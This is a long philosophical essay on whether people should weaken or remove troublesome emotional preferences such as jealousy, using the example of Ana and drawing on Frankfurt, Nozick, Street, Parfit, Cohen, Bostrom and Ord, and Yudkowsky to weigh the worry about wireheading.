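# Keeping or removing troublesome human feelings, and the worry about wireheading

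## The question and the ideas it depends on

An emotional preference is a liking, an aversion or a wish that shows in what a person feels. For example, the wish to be a partner's only love shows as jealousy. Long grief, boredom and the longing for one particular person come from similar preferences. Evolution and personal history produced these preferences, and either could easily have produced different ones. Many cause friction, meaning conflict, frustration or distress, for the people who have them or for others nearby. Training, drugs or future technology could soften some of them. Whether anyone should want that is an ethical question, and one worry is wireheading, which means producing pleasure or satisfaction directly in the brain, bypassing the things those feelings were about.

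Take Ana, whose partner spends every Thursday evening with a woman he used to love. They eat and talk, and then he comes home. He hides nothing, and Ana has no false beliefs about these evenings, but she is miserable whenever he goes. Her distress could end in three ways. He could change the arrangement, by giving up the Thursdays or by bringing Ana along. Ana could leave him and find a partner who has no such friend. Or Ana could lose the feeling, through therapy, a drug or a procedure not yet invented, and he would keep going out on Thursdays without it upsetting her.

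If he changes the arrangement, he and his friend both lose something. If Ana leaves, she and he lose each other. If the feeling goes, nobody except Ana gives anything up, which makes this remedy look easy and gives other people a motive to recommend it. A new arrangement or a new partner would change Ana's situation to fit her preference, whereas removing the feeling changes Ana so that she no longer minds lacking what she wanted. Smoothing here means weakening or removing a feeling because of the friction it causes.

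### Idiosyncratic and arbitrary

It is tempting to wave Ana's jealousy away as idiosyncratic, or as arbitrary. Each word can mean two things.

A preference may be idiosyncratic because it is peculiar to one person or because it is peculiar to humans. Perhaps most people in Ana's position would not mind a dinner, and she minds because her father used to go out on Thursdays and one week did not come back. Most people can feel jealousy, but a reasonable mind with a different evolutionary past might not. Ana's case probably mixes the two, since she shares the capacity for jealousy with most people but has an unusual trigger for it. Removing the trigger would make her more like other people, while removing the capacity would make her less like them.

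A preference can be called "arbitrary" because of its origin or because its holder can't give reasons for it. Suppose Ana became a nurse because the course she wanted was full. Her love of nursing began by accident, but she can give plenty of reasons for it. She can say little about why she would rather not feel pain, though that aversion is hardly an accident, since almost any animal that has to keep its body in one piece would evolve something similar. It is more useful to call a preference arbitrary when its holder can give no further reason for having it rather than another, whatever its history.

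By that standard everybody has arbitrary preferences, because at some point we can give no further reason for what we want. Ana minds the Thursdays because she wants to be the only person he loves in that way, and she has no further reason for wanting that. Tomasik (2014), an essayist who writes about reducing suffering, accepts something like this about himself. Evolution shaped his motives to spread his genes, but he does not care about spreading them. He finds his purpose in what he calls "spandrel impulses". A spandrel is a by-product that natural selection never favoured for its own sake.

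### Wanting to want

Ana may also have a view about her own jealousy. A first-order preference is about things in the world, such as how her partner spends Thursdays, while a second-order preference is about which preferences to have. In his 1971 paper "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt based a theory of free will on this distinction and used addicts to illustrate it.

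The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He still desires the drug, since otherwise he would not be an addict, as Rostbøll points out, but he does not want to want it. He wants both to take the drug and to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to be the one that moves him to act. Frankfurt calls this kind of wish a second-order volition. If the addict takes the drug anyway, he can meaningfully say that he was moved by "a force other than his own", in Frankfurt's words, quoted in course notes from Pomona College. The willing addict has the same craving and approves of it. If it ever lost its hold on him, he would do whatever was necessary to get it back, according to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*. Frankfurt contrasts both men with the wanton, who may feel torn between desires but has no preference about which one he acts on.

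On this theory, a person exercises free will by bringing their will into line with their second-order volitions. According to a lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, the unwilling addict's will is therefore not free, whichever way he acts.

Imagine two Anas who feel the same pang of jealousy. One hates being jealous and would be glad to wake up without it. The other regards jealousy as part of how she loves this man, and would want it back if it faded. A drug that ended the pang would help the unwilling Ana to be the way she wants to be, but it would be closer to an injury for the willing Ana.

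Frankfurt's theory has to be extended somewhat to cover Ana's jealousy, because his volitions concern desires that move people to act, and she may never act on it. The source of her second-order preferences also matters. If her partner has spent a year telling her that jealousy is childish, her wish to be rid of it may be no more her own than the jealousy is. Someone could also produce the same inner harmony by leaving the jealousy alone and making her approve of it. Frankfurt has a partial answer. He thinks a person can feel the lack of free will on noticing that he did not bring about the match between his will and his volitions himself. If Ana's partner slipped a drug into her tea to remove her jealousy, the change would fail that test, even if she had been hoping for it.

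### What the rats did

The wires in "wireheading" are electrodes. In the early 1950s James Olds, a psychologist trained more in theory than in experiment, came to Donald Hebb's laboratory at McGill University, where a graduate student, Peter Milner, taught him to implant them. Olds meant to study a midbrain region that controls sleep, but in one rat the electrode missed and ended up in a different nerve pathway. Thompson (1999), in *James Olds*, reprints Olds's account of what happened next. The experimenters gave the rat a mild shock to the brain whenever it went to corner A of a large box, and it kept returning there. At first they thought it was just curious. On the second day they drew it to corner B within five minutes by giving it a small shock for each step. Later they withheld food for 24 hours and put the rat on a T-shaped platform, with mash at the end of both arms and brain stimulation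 halfway down the right one. The rat learned to run to the halfway point and stop there, and it never went on to the food.

Olds and Milner (1954) measured the effect in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*. The neuroscience blog NeuWrite West describes the experiment in *Olds & Milner, 1954*. For three hours, each press of a lever sent current into the rat's brain; then, for thirty minutes, the lever did nothing. The experimenters divided the time into 30-second intervals and calculated the share in which the rat pressed at least once. They counted a site as rewarding if the rat pressed more with the current on, as one where it avoided stimulation if it pressed less, and as neutral if the current made no difference. They found all three kinds of site. In the septal area, near the middle of the brain, they judged the control they gained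 over the animal through the reward to be "extreme".

*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) later reported rates of up to 7,000 presses an hour at one site. Well-fed rats crossed a floor that gave their feet painful shocks to reach the next lever, and they put up with more pain for it than rats did for food after a day without eating. One animal with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again. The craving had limits elsewhere in the brain. A rat with an electrode in the septal area pressed about as many times in a full day of free access as it did in one hour when it got only an hour a day.

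All of these are counts of what rats did. Olds himself wrote of translating the strength of "desire" into response frequency, and he at first took the pressing as a sign that the stimulation was pleasant, according to the review *Endogenous opioids in the olfactory tubercle and their roles in olfaction*. Later research undermined this inference from pressing to pleasure, natural as it seems.

In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, the neuroscientist Kent Berridge (2018) describes how he came to doubt that the brain chemical dopamine carries pleasure, as he and most of his colleagues believed in the 1980s. To test the idea, he needed to measure pleasure separately from effort, so he used facial reactions. Human infants lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one, and rats react similarly. When Berridge's group destroyed nearly all the dopamine in rats' brains, the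 animals lost all motivation to eat, but their faces responded to sweetness exactly as before. When the group switched on an electrode that promoted dopamine release, the rats ate avidly but showed no more enjoyment than usual. Berridge calls the motivational pull "wanting" and the pleasure reaction "liking". "Liking" depends on small patches of tissue, about a cubic millimetre each in a rat, where opioids and some other chemicals, but not dopamine, can double or triple the reaction.

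Studies of people support the same conclusion. Drugs that block dopamine reduce how much people say they want more of a food or drug, but not how much they say they like it. Some Parkinson's patients who take medicines that act directly on dopamine receptors begin to gamble or shop compulsively, apparently without getting any more pleasure from what they win or buy.

Berridge concludes only that the electrodes of the 1950s and 1960s "may" not have caused much pleasure. By "liking" he means a reaction that an observer can detect, which need not come with a conscious feeling. Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, regards the split between seeking a reward and enjoying it as only apparent. On his theory, genes specify a reward once, and that specification explains both why an animal works for the reward and what it feels on getting it. This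 is economical, but damage could still impair the machinery for one without impairing the machinery for the other, as seems to have happened in Berridge's rats. At the least, the fact that a rat keeps pressing a lever, or a person a button, is poor evidence that either feels intense pleasure.

That leaves two versions of wireheading. A device that makes Ana press a button all day without enjoying it has nothing to recommend it. The hard case is a device that gives her real pleasure. In *Wireheading, Hedons, Preferences*, the blogger jefftk (2012) thinks it reasonable to assume that we could work out what we are stimulating and aim for pleasure. Some writers use the word more loosely. Tomasik defines wireheading as faking reward signals, and reports a friend's suggestion that junk food, video games and sex with birth control are moving all of society towards it. A definition broad enough to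 include contraception would include almost any relief Ana could seek, so the narrower definition, which requires that pleasure bypass its objects, is more useful.

### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's famous thought experiment *The Experience Machine* (1974) is also about getting pleasure without the things we normally take pleasure in. He imagined a device that could give a person any experience. You float in a tank with electrodes on your brain, and it seems to you that you are writing a great novel or making a friend. You choose two years' worth of experiences at a time from a large library, and while you are in the tank you don't know you are there. Nozick asks whether you would plug in for life.

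Nozick expected readers to refuse, and he gave three reasons. People want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, and there is no answer to whether someone long in the tank is brave or kind. They also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made. He concluded that something matters to us besides how our lives feel from the inside. In 1989 he added a more ordinary example of a contented person whose friends snicker at his work, whose children detest him and whose seemingly faithful partner has secret affairs. Few people would wish that life on their own children, however pleasant it felt. Nozick wrote that we want our emotions to rest on facts and to be "fitting". A fitting emotion represents its object correctly, as grief does when something precious is lost.

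The conclusion is narrow because Nozick asked only whether plugging in would be the very best life. He did not object in principle to spending some time in the machine, and he was not comparing it with a life of torture. His argument is also not a defence of painful feelings as such. If Ana really is losing something on Thursdays, her distress keeps her in touch with that fact, and removing it would cut a connection of the kind Nozick valued. But if she is losing nothing, her distress is in a sense mistaken, and she would see her life more accurately without it.

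The transformation machine, a less famous device in the same pages, is closer to Ana's situation. It turns people into whatever sort of person they would like to be, so long as they remain themselves. Nozick used it to argue that people want more than good experiences and a good character, since nobody would improve himself in the machine and then enter the tank. He did not say that nobody should use it, but he found all these machines disturbing because they live our lives for us. The same objection might apply to a pill that did Ana's work of coming to terms with Thursdays.

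Surveys can find out how many people refuse the tank, but why they refuse matters more here. Tomasik's explanation is that people care about their children, their friends and the state of the world as well as their own happiness, so the machine is a bad choice by the values they hold before plugging in, though it would seem perfect once they were inside. jefftk runs into the same problem when he imagines a government that wires people up by force. The idea repels him, and he considers giving weight to what people prefer instead of how happy they are. He then has to specify their current preferences, since someone who had tried the stimulation might strongly want it to continue.

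Nozick would not have been satisfied with this. He held that connection to reality is important whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it is important. The disagreement matters for smoothing because, if refusal only expresses a person's current values, changing those values first would remove the objection, whereas if Nozick is right, the objection would remain. Ana will not miss her jealousy once it is gone, but on his view that doesn't show whether she was right to give it up.

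### Four different changes

Arguments about Ana often confuse four changes that somebody might make to her. The first is to remove a single painful feeling. She would stop suffering on Thursdays, but the rest of her emotional life would stay as it was, and she might still think it would be nicer if he stayed in. The second is to raise her hedonic set point, which is psychologists' term for the level of mood a person tends to return to after good or bad events. It could rise while her jealousy remained, so Thursdays would still be her worst evenings, but less bad. The third, more intimate change is to replace a desire. Ana used to want to be his only love, but now she would want him to have other attachments, so the dinners would please her. Her standard for how well things are going would change along with her feelings. The fourth is to stimulate reward directly, with an electrode or a drug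 that gives her pleasure whatever he does.

To tell them apart, suppose that one Thursday her partner has an accident on the way home. Ana without jealousy is frightened for him. Ana with the higher set point is frightened too, though she may recover sooner. Ana with the new desire is also frightened for him, and may worry about his friend as well. Ana with the electrode still feels her pleasure, because it never depended on him. Only the electrode is wireheading in the narrow sense. Removing her jealousy takes away a pain without producing any pleasure, and leaves her other feelings tied to what happens around her.

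The boundaries are less firm in practice than in the example. A drug aimed at jealousy might also dull tenderness. A person's set point for mood could rise so far that an accident hardly affected them. Someone who has replaced one inconvenient desire may notice how easy it was and go on to replace others.

So two claims need testing, and a person could accept either while rejecting the other. The first is that arbitrary preferences are worth keeping: Ana has some reason to keep her jealousy, or some of her other attachments, even though she can give no further reason for having them and they do her some harm. If she has such a reason, it must also be strong enough to count against a good deal of misery. The second is that removing troublesome preferences leads step by step to wireheading, because whatever justifies the first removal justifies the next one equally well, until her feelings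 are no longer about anything. This second claim fails if Ana can name a place to stop, give a reason for stopping there, and still find that reason convincing after the changes she has already made.

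## Whether an accidental origin makes a preference less worth keeping

Someone who wants Ana to take the drug might argue from the origins of her jealousy. Her ancestors who guarded their mates probably left more descendants than those who didn't, and her father's disappearance then tied the feeling to Thursdays. Neither cause had anything to do with whether being a man's only love is worth wanting. If Ana had had different ancestors, or her father had come home, she would have wanted something else and felt just as sure of it. So her wanting to be his only love is no evidence that it is worth having, and gives her no reason to put up with misery or to ask him to cancel his dinners.

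Philosophers call this a debunking argument, because it undermines an attitude by explaining how someone came to have it. Such arguments work well against beliefs. Suppose Ana also believed that her partner was about to leave her, with no grounds except what her father did. Her father's conduct is a poor guide to her partner's, so once she saw the connection, she should stop trusting the belief until she had better evidence. Jealousy often comes with beliefs like this, and losing them may remove much of the pain.

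But Ana has a wish, not a false belief about Thursdays, and it is harder to see how a wish could be wrong because of its cause. A belief is right if it matches the facts, so we have grounds to doubt a belief whose cause is unconnected with the facts. Unless wishes also ought to match something, the argument fails at its last step, which goes from "her wish is no evidence" to "her wish gives her no reason".

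### Ash and the ice cream

*You are not too irrational to know your preferences*, a therapist's post on the forum LessWrong, contains a story with the same structure. On the way home from dinner with Bryce, Ash sees an ice cream shop and wants to stop. Bryce objects that ice cream is just a "superstimulus" of sugar and dairy that Ash evolved to enjoy. Bryce adds that it might make Ash fatter, poorer and shorter-lived, and that the money would do more good if Ash spent it on malaria nets. Ash accepts all this and still wants ice cream, which Bryce calls stupid.

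Bryce mostly mentions downsides of eating ice cream, which can be good reasons not to buy any. But the remark about evolution is a criticism of the desire itself, and it gives Ash nothing to weigh, because Ash never cited evolution as a reason to think ice cream is good.

The therapist's main point is that wants are not beliefs. People feel them or they don't, and reasoning starts when they decide what to do about them. Calling someone's choice irrational requires understanding their goals and knowing something they don't about why the choice will fail to achieve them. Bryce does neither. Later Bryce offers to find something healthier that tastes as good, as if any tasty thing would do, but Ash wants ice cream and can't say much more than that. The therapist thinks nobody has to justify such a preference, or feeling hurt by a remark that others think harmless, or wanting something their community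 looks down on. The post is partly a warning, since the therapist has met many people whose partners, friends or parents used the word "rational" to shame them out of what they wanted.

This leaves some room to criticize the beliefs people add to their wants. Wishing your partner would wash the dishes now and then is only a want, even if your partner earns five times as much as you. Insisting that a partner who never washes them can't love you adds a belief that may be false. Ana's wish to be her partner's only love is like the first case. Concluding that his dinners prove he doesn't love her would be like the second.

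One reader of the post objected by replacing the ice cream with meth, which makes Bryce look like a good friend. The therapist answered that the reasons against meth are much stronger, but that they are reasons not to take it, which is a separate matter from wanting it. Another reader thought that a smoker's craving contains a false prediction that the next cigarette will be good to have. Somebody else replied that the prediction is often true over a short enough period. If so, the conflict between the craving and the wish to quit may be only about which period matters more, not about the facts.

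Another commenter argued that desires, like beliefs, can be irrational by contradicting each other, and gave a rule from utility theory. If someone gives two outcomes the probabilities p and q, rates them x and y, and is sure that they can't both happen, their rating for "one or the other" should be the weighted average (px + qy)/(p + q). Say Ana's partner will either dine alone with his friend, which she rates at −10, or bring her along, which she rates at +2, and she thinks these equally likely. Then she should rate "he has dinner with his friend" at −4. If she rates it at −10, her desires are inconsistent. But the rule only tests whether desires are consistent with each other. Someone who rated the dinner without her at +10 could also satisfy it, and it doesn't take into account where a desire came from.

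The hardest comments for the therapist to answer are about how tastes change over time with what people do. Someone who dislikes a strange flavour may come to like it after a few tries. When one reader moves to a new city, they avoid buying ice cream at the corner store even once, because one visit tends to lead to dozens. The therapist agrees that people can change their wants over time, though not just by deciding to in the moment. But Ash can then ask whether to remain someone who wants ice cream, and "I just want it" doesn't answer that question. Ana can use the therapist's argument against a partner who calls her jealousy stupid, but it doesn't settle whether she should take the drug.

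The same gap appears in *You cannot be mistaken about (not) wanting to wirehead*, another post from the same community. Some people argue that those who refuse wireheading are mistaken about what they want, since they would prefer it if they knew what it felt like. The writer once used a similar argument but later decided that no argument can show people to be wrong about what they want. If that is right, it applies to people who want wireheading as much as to those who refuse it.

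### How means became ends

Bryce could make a stronger argument from evolution. People like sugar because it helped keep their ancestors alive. Now that sugar shortens lives, the liking no longer serves that purpose, so Ash might as well drop it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, explained why this doesn't follow in his 2007 essay "Thou Art Godshatter". The word "godshatter" comes from a Vernor Vinge novel in which a dying god leaves fragments of itself in a human mind. Natural selection favours whatever spreads genes, but it has no foresight, and it produced people with many separate desires, such as those for sweetness, sex and company, rather than the single aim of spreading their genes. Each of these desires tended to lead to descendants in the conditions of the time. Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* describes the result as "decontextualized unconditional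 emotions", meaning that people want these things for their own sake, whether or not they lead to reproduction.

Yudkowsky gives boredom as an example. A creature that looks for food must sometimes try new places, but once it has found a very good one, it would do best to keep going back. Yet people go on wanting novelty for its own sake. He thinks this desire is a peculiar product of human evolution that most possible minds would lack.

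The same applies to jealousy. Even if it once helped people raise children, Ana would be no less jealous if she could never have any. Someone who tells her that the feeling has outlived its purpose is talking about why natural selection favored it. That was never her purpose, just as spreading his genes was never Tomasik's.

Yudkowsky argues that changing a value for the better requires a standard of what is better, and that we can find such a standard only among the values we already have. This argument is separate from his further claim that losing one value could ruin the rest. He does not conclude that people should keep every desire they happen to have. If Ana gives up jealousy for the sake of peaceful evenings, she is relying on her liking for peace, which also arose by accident.

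### Street's dilemma

The philosopher Sharon Street used the influence of evolution to argue against realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad, or some reasons hold, independently of all the attitudes people have or would have on reflection. If realism is true, there is something Ana's wishes ought to match after all.

*A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street 2006) starts from the premise that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what humans value. Across cultures, people think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and hardly anyone thinks that altruism deserves punishment. People also think that one good turn deserves another, and chimpanzees seem to feel something similar when another chimpanzee has groomed them or shared food. Street thinks selection acted on basic tendencies to feel that one thing calls for another,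 rather than on finished moral judgements, and that our judgements grew out of these tendencies. She admits that the details are speculative. If humans had evolved more like bonobos, she writes, they would feel that all kinds of circumstances called for sex with many partners, and their considered judgements would differ to match.

The realist has to explain how this influence relates to the independent truths about value. If there is no relation, Street writes, trusting our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We might arrive, but only by luck. A realist may reply that we can correct our values by reflecting on them. Street answers that reflecting on values means testing some of them against others, and if all of them are distorted, so are the ones we use for testing.

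Suppose instead that evolution did shape our values in line with truths about value, because ancestors who could grasp those truths did better than those who couldn't. This is a scientific hypothesis, and Street thinks a simpler one is better. Just as a reflex makes us pull our hand away from a hot surface, the feeling that we ought to help a crying child leads us to help. Parents with this feeling will tend to have more surviving children whether or not it is true that they ought to help, so we can explain the feeling without assuming that it is true. Street concludes that value depends on our attitudes.

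In a realist reply to Street, *Darwin and moral realism*, Skarsaune (2011) picks a claim about value and argues that the realist can accept the first side of her dilemma if the claim is true and the second if it is false. He thinks that in either case she has added nothing to the doubts realists already faced about how anyone knows what is valuable.

Ana need not wait for them to settle this, because neither outcome counts against her jealousy in particular. If Street is right, there is no independent truth that her wish could fail to match, so its evolutionary origin is not a defect. If realism is true and evolution has distorted our values, it has probably also distorted the judgement that Ana's pain is bad, and the case for the drug rests entirely on that judgement. Nobody can dismiss her jealousy because it evolved and then rely on an equally evolved aversion to misery. A realist could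 reply that pain is special, since anyone in pain can tell directly that it is bad. That may be true, but the objection to jealousy would then rest on what pain is like, not on where jealousy came from.

Realists about value can also make room for accidental preferences. The philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote that one would have to be "dotty" to think that the most personal and idiosyncratic kinds of value lie in the objects themselves. *Value realism and idiosyncrasy* defends the view Nagel dismissed, even for tastes in food, arguing that value can be in the object although people properly respond to it in different ways. If so, thousands of people may be truly worth loving, and Ana's history explains only why she came to love this one.

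### Pain on Tuesdays

Perhaps we can condemn a preference for its content rather than its origin. In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild pain on Wednesday. He knows the agony will hurt as much as on any other day and that he will mind it when it comes, and he has no strange beliefs about Tuesdays. Parfit thought this preference irrational in itself, because the man has a strong reason to avoid the much worse pain, and the day of the week gives him no reason to choose it.

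In 2009 Street published a defence of this man. The philosopher Richard Chappell rejects it in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), where he reports a difficulty she raises about the example. If the man's indifference ends at midnight, as Tuesday begins, he spends the day regretting the operation he booked for it. His Monday self has then effectively plotted to make his Tuesday self suffer. That certainly looks irrational, but perhaps only because he is in conflict with himself. If he instead stays indifferent all through Tuesday, it is hard to see in what sense he is in agony.

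Street's wider view is that if all a person's values really fitted together, no further fact would make him mistaken, however odd he was. This is difficult to test by intuition, because anyone who pictures Parfit's man is likely to picture an ordinary person who will be very sorry on Tuesday, and that person naturally seems to be making a mistake.

We also risk calling preferences irrational mainly because they are rare. Parfit's character Proximus cares more about the near future than the far, and would wholeheartedly put off a mild pain now even if it meant an intense one later. In *Temporal Neutrality* (2007), Chappell finds this irrational and agrees that mere differences in timing cannot matter to reason. Yet most people are a little like Proximus. Nearly everyone is also relieved when something painful is over, though a past pain hurt just as much as a future one would, and many philosophers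 consider this relief obviously rational. If Tuesday indifference were as common, it might have as many defenders.

Still, Parfit's objection has some force against part of what Ana feels. Suppose she would be content if her partner met his friend on Tuesdays. The evenings would be the same in every way she cares about, so she would be treating them differently for no reason she accepts. She could ask him to change the day, or try to lose the association, without giving up anything she values.

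Ana's wish to be her partner's only love does not depend on a date in this way. Whom he loves affects whom he thinks about and whom he would go to in an emergency. Other people can understand what she minds even if they wouldn't mind it themselves. Parfit could still ask why she should care about being the only one if her partner loves her no less, and Ana may have no answer. But Parfit would need to show that exclusive love offers nothing to care about, which is much harder than making his case about Tuesdays.

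### Why keep this one?

Ana's partner can now grant that her wish is no worse for being an accident, and instead offer her a drug that would make her glad of his other attachments. The new wish would be just as arbitrary as the old one and much more convenient. An accidental origin is no more a reason to keep a preference than to drop it, so it is unclear what Ana can say in favor of her current wish except that she already has it.

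The political philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that something like this could sometimes be enough. His *Rescuing conservatism* (2011) defends a bias in favour of keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. He accepts that people with this bias will sometimes end up with less value than they could have had. The bias has limits, and a review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book that contains the essay, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls it "non-absolute".

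Cohen describes two ways of valuing something that go beyond how much value it contains. In particular valuing, a person values a thing as the particular valuable thing it is. Someone who values a painting this way would not burn it to get a slightly better one. In personal valuing, a person values a thing because of its special relation to them. Cohen's example was a worn pencil eraser he had kept for decades, which few others would have wanted. He briefly adds that we should accept some things as given.

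Ana already has this attitude to her partner. She could look for a man who is just like him except that he is free on Thursdays, but she wants him rather than a better version of him. If that is reasonable, perhaps she can also reasonably prefer the love she has for him, jealousy included, to a more convenient love.

But conservatism about value gives us reason to keep only things that have value. Nobody has a reason to keep a toothache merely because it exists. To claim particular value for her jealousy, Ana has to say what is good about it. Most plausibly, the good thing is her love, and the jealousy is part of it. She then has to show that the love would not survive without the jealousy. Personal value is easier to establish, since an eraser can matter to its owner while being worth almost nothing in itself. Ana has this kind of reason to keep her jealousy if she treasures it as part of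 her history with this man, but not if she hates being jealous.

Some philosophers would explain Cohen's examples without his principle. One can think it lucky that people prefer their actual friends to better possible ones, and still regard this preference as a distortion produced by love. In *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, Sass (2021) observes that consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, can count a thing's historical significance as part of its value, so keeping the old thing need not mean accepting less value. Ana's way of loving has ten years of history that the substitute lacks. Sass allows that intuition may still favour something stronger than this. The difference matters for Ana because a new way of loving would build up its own history, which would gradually weaken the consequentialist's reason for keeping the old one.

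Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, distinguishes three explanations of why we should preserve a valuable thing. They appeal to the fact that it exists, to people's attitudes towards it, and to the effect on the object itself. Nebel thinks the third can solve problems with the other two. It suits paintings better than feelings, because it is odd to suppose that a pill could wrong Ana's jealousy. The pill could harm Ana, though, so on this explanation we should ask what the change would do to her.

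### Keeping human nature

In *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (2013), Jonathan Pugh, Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu considered whether Cohen's view counts against technologies that would improve people. They develop the argument that, roughly, human beings are valuable as they are, so we have reason to preserve our nature even if a change would make it better. They think this improves on earlier objections to enhancement in several ways but fails as a sweeping objection. Conservatism may even support enhancements that preserve what is valuable in people, although Pugh and his colleagues allow that it may restrict *how* we change ourselves.

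The objection doesn't rule out every change. Removing one painful feeling doesn't replace a person, just as cleaning a painting doesn't replace the painting. *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias* uses the philosopher Nicholas Agar's distinction between remaining the same person over time and keeping what makes one's continued life meaningful or valuable. Ana would survive the drug, but she might still wonder whether the woman who cheerfully waves him off on Thursdays has everything that Ana cares about in her own life.

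*Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2016) examines a different defence of human nature, on which we may be partial to it because it is ours, as we may be partial to ourselves and our families, and not because it has special value. This partiality might give humans a reason to keep their capacity for jealousy, a reason that a newly arrived, more even-tempered species would not share. But partiality to family members does not usually extend to their faults. Parents love their asthmatic son without being partial to his asthma. So someone who defends jealousy this way still has to show that it isn't a fault.

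Cohen's view can even support taking the drug. Danaher argues in *An Evaluative Conservative Case for Biomedical Enhancement* that people may need biomedical enhancement to maintain their present values as technology advances. Similarly, if Ana's misery is slowly damaging a good relationship, and her partner won't give up his friend, she may have to lose the jealousy to keep the relationship. A conservative would then have to decide which of these two existing things is more valuable, and most people would say the relationship.

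### Turning jealousy up

In 2006, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord published the reversal test, a way to detect status quo bias, which is an inappropriate preference for how things already are. The test applies to anything that could increase or decrease. Someone who thinks a change in either direction would be bad should explain why the current level can't be improved on. If they don't, Bostrom and Ord suspect status quo bias. Their main example was human intelligence.

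If someone offered Ana a drug that would make her more jealous, so that she also minded her partner's lunches with his sister, she would refuse at once. If she also refuses a drug that would make her less jealous, she has to explain why her present level is about right. It would be a remarkable coincidence if natural selection and her father's absence had produced exactly the amount that suits her life. She can't appeal to evolution either, because if it shaped jealousy at all, it favored the level that left her ancestors with the most descendants. She could fairly object that the second drug might have side effects, such as dulling her tenderness, but that objection wouldn't apply if the drug were safe.

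The comparison also applies to Ben, who has never felt jealous. If someone offered him Ana's jealousy, he would probably refuse, and it is hard to say he would be overlooking a reason to accept. If Ana and Ben each prefer the temperament they happen to have, they can't both be right about which amount of jealousy is *best*.

They might still both be reasonable. In a 2015 paper, Jacob Nebel argued that status quo bias is sometimes fully rational. On some theories, whether a preference is rational depends only on how it fits with the person's other attitudes, and Nebel thinks these theories provide no good grounds for condemning a preference for the status quo. On other theories, it depends on whether the object of the preference deserves it. Cohen's reason, that an existing valuable thing can deserve a loyalty that a merely possible one does not, may apply on these theories. Ana can then pass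 the reversal test without claiming that her level of jealousy is the best one, because she favours it as part of a love that already exists.

Nebel's reply applies to fewer cases than it may seem to. People grow attached to a person, a home or a way of loving, but hardly anyone is attached to a quantity of distress. If Ana could feel half as bad on Thursdays and still want to be her partner's only love, it is hard to name anything valuable she would have lost. The reply is much stronger when the drug would remove the wish itself.

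We can adapt Bostrom and Ord's second test to jealousy. Suppose a chemical is about to enter the water supply and make everyone more jealous, so people take a permanent treatment that exactly cancels the effect. Years later the chemical disappears, and the treatment leaves everyone less jealous than they are today. Most people would presumably say that they shouldn't take something to become as jealous as before. By Bostrom and Ord's reasoning, this suggests that those who object to becoming less jealous today are showing status quo bias.

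A follower of Cohen can accept that answer, because by then the milder love would be the existing one, with its own history and claim to protection. But Ana's partner would quickly notice that if conservatism gives Ana a reason to refuse the drug today, it will also give her a reason not to reverse its effects once she has taken it.

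## What is lost when one kind of feeling, or the variety between people, disappears

Cohen's conservatism gives Ana a reason to keep the valuable things she already has, but not a way to judge how much she would lose by giving one up. That depends partly on what the rest of her life would be worth without it. Losing jealousy, boredom or grief might be like running out of parsley, which makes a soup slightly duller, or like running out of water, which makes soup impossible.

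The number of people who make the change also matters. If only Ana stops being jealous, plenty of other people still feel jealousy, but if everybody stops, something may disappear that no single person's choice would have removed.

### A mind that is never bored

Yudkowsky thinks that losing even one of certain human values could make the future nearly worthless. In *Value is Fragile*, he is concerned mainly with artificial minds, which might one day control the future, and he imagines minds that have every human value but one.

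Suppose a mind has every human value except boredom, here meaning the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It would work out which experience is best by its own standards, then repeat that experience until the end of time, because it would see nothing wrong with the millionth repetition.

Another of Yudkowsky's imagined minds wants the feelings that people most enjoy, but doesn't care whether they are about anything real. It feels that it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. It even feels that its life is full of novelty. Yudkowsky describes it as having become its own experience machine. He thinks its future would have been good if it had also wanted real discoveries and real friends.

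He calls value fragile because he thinks losing any one of several human values would leave a future with almost nothing of worth, though he adds that this isn't true of every value. He also expects such a loss to be permanent, because nobody would want the value back afterwards.

Unlike jealousy, both of Yudkowsky's examples, boredom and the wish for feelings to be about something real, can affect almost anything a person does. If Ana lost that wish, she could be just as happy about a friend's recovery while the friend was still ill, but losing only her jealousy wouldn't have that effect. Someone could therefore accept everything Yudkowsky says about his two minds and still think that jealousy is parsley.

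### Which repetitions are boring

Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* ranks boredom with sympathy and consciousness as the human qualities it would be worst to lose. Roughly, he thinks an activity becomes old when there are no more insights to gain from it. Playing the same level of a video game forever ought to be boring, even if the pixels were a slightly different shade each time. He doesn't mean that all repetition should bore us, since nobody would want to get bored with breathing.

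He makes exceptions at two extremes. Some processes, like breathing, are so basic that we can't avoid repeating them, and they make more interesting activities possible. Others, like thinking, are part of who we are and so general that they allow endless variety. He believes we should look for novelty in between. By this standard, Ana needn't be bored after ten years with the same man, since loving him leaves room for thousands of different conversations. One reader of the post suggested sexual fidelity as a case where people may value not getting bored.

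Yudkowsky also allows that boredom could be better than it is. He admits to a small, unreasonable fear that if he ever fully understood how intelligence works, every problem would look to him like the same procedure. But he thinks a mind that could edit itself might reasonably choose not to be bored by certain levels of its own workings. So he can value boredom very highly and still approve of removing some of it. If a radiologist took a pill that kept her interested in the four-hundredth healthy lung she examined and wore off by the evening, she would not be on her way to replaying one experience forever.

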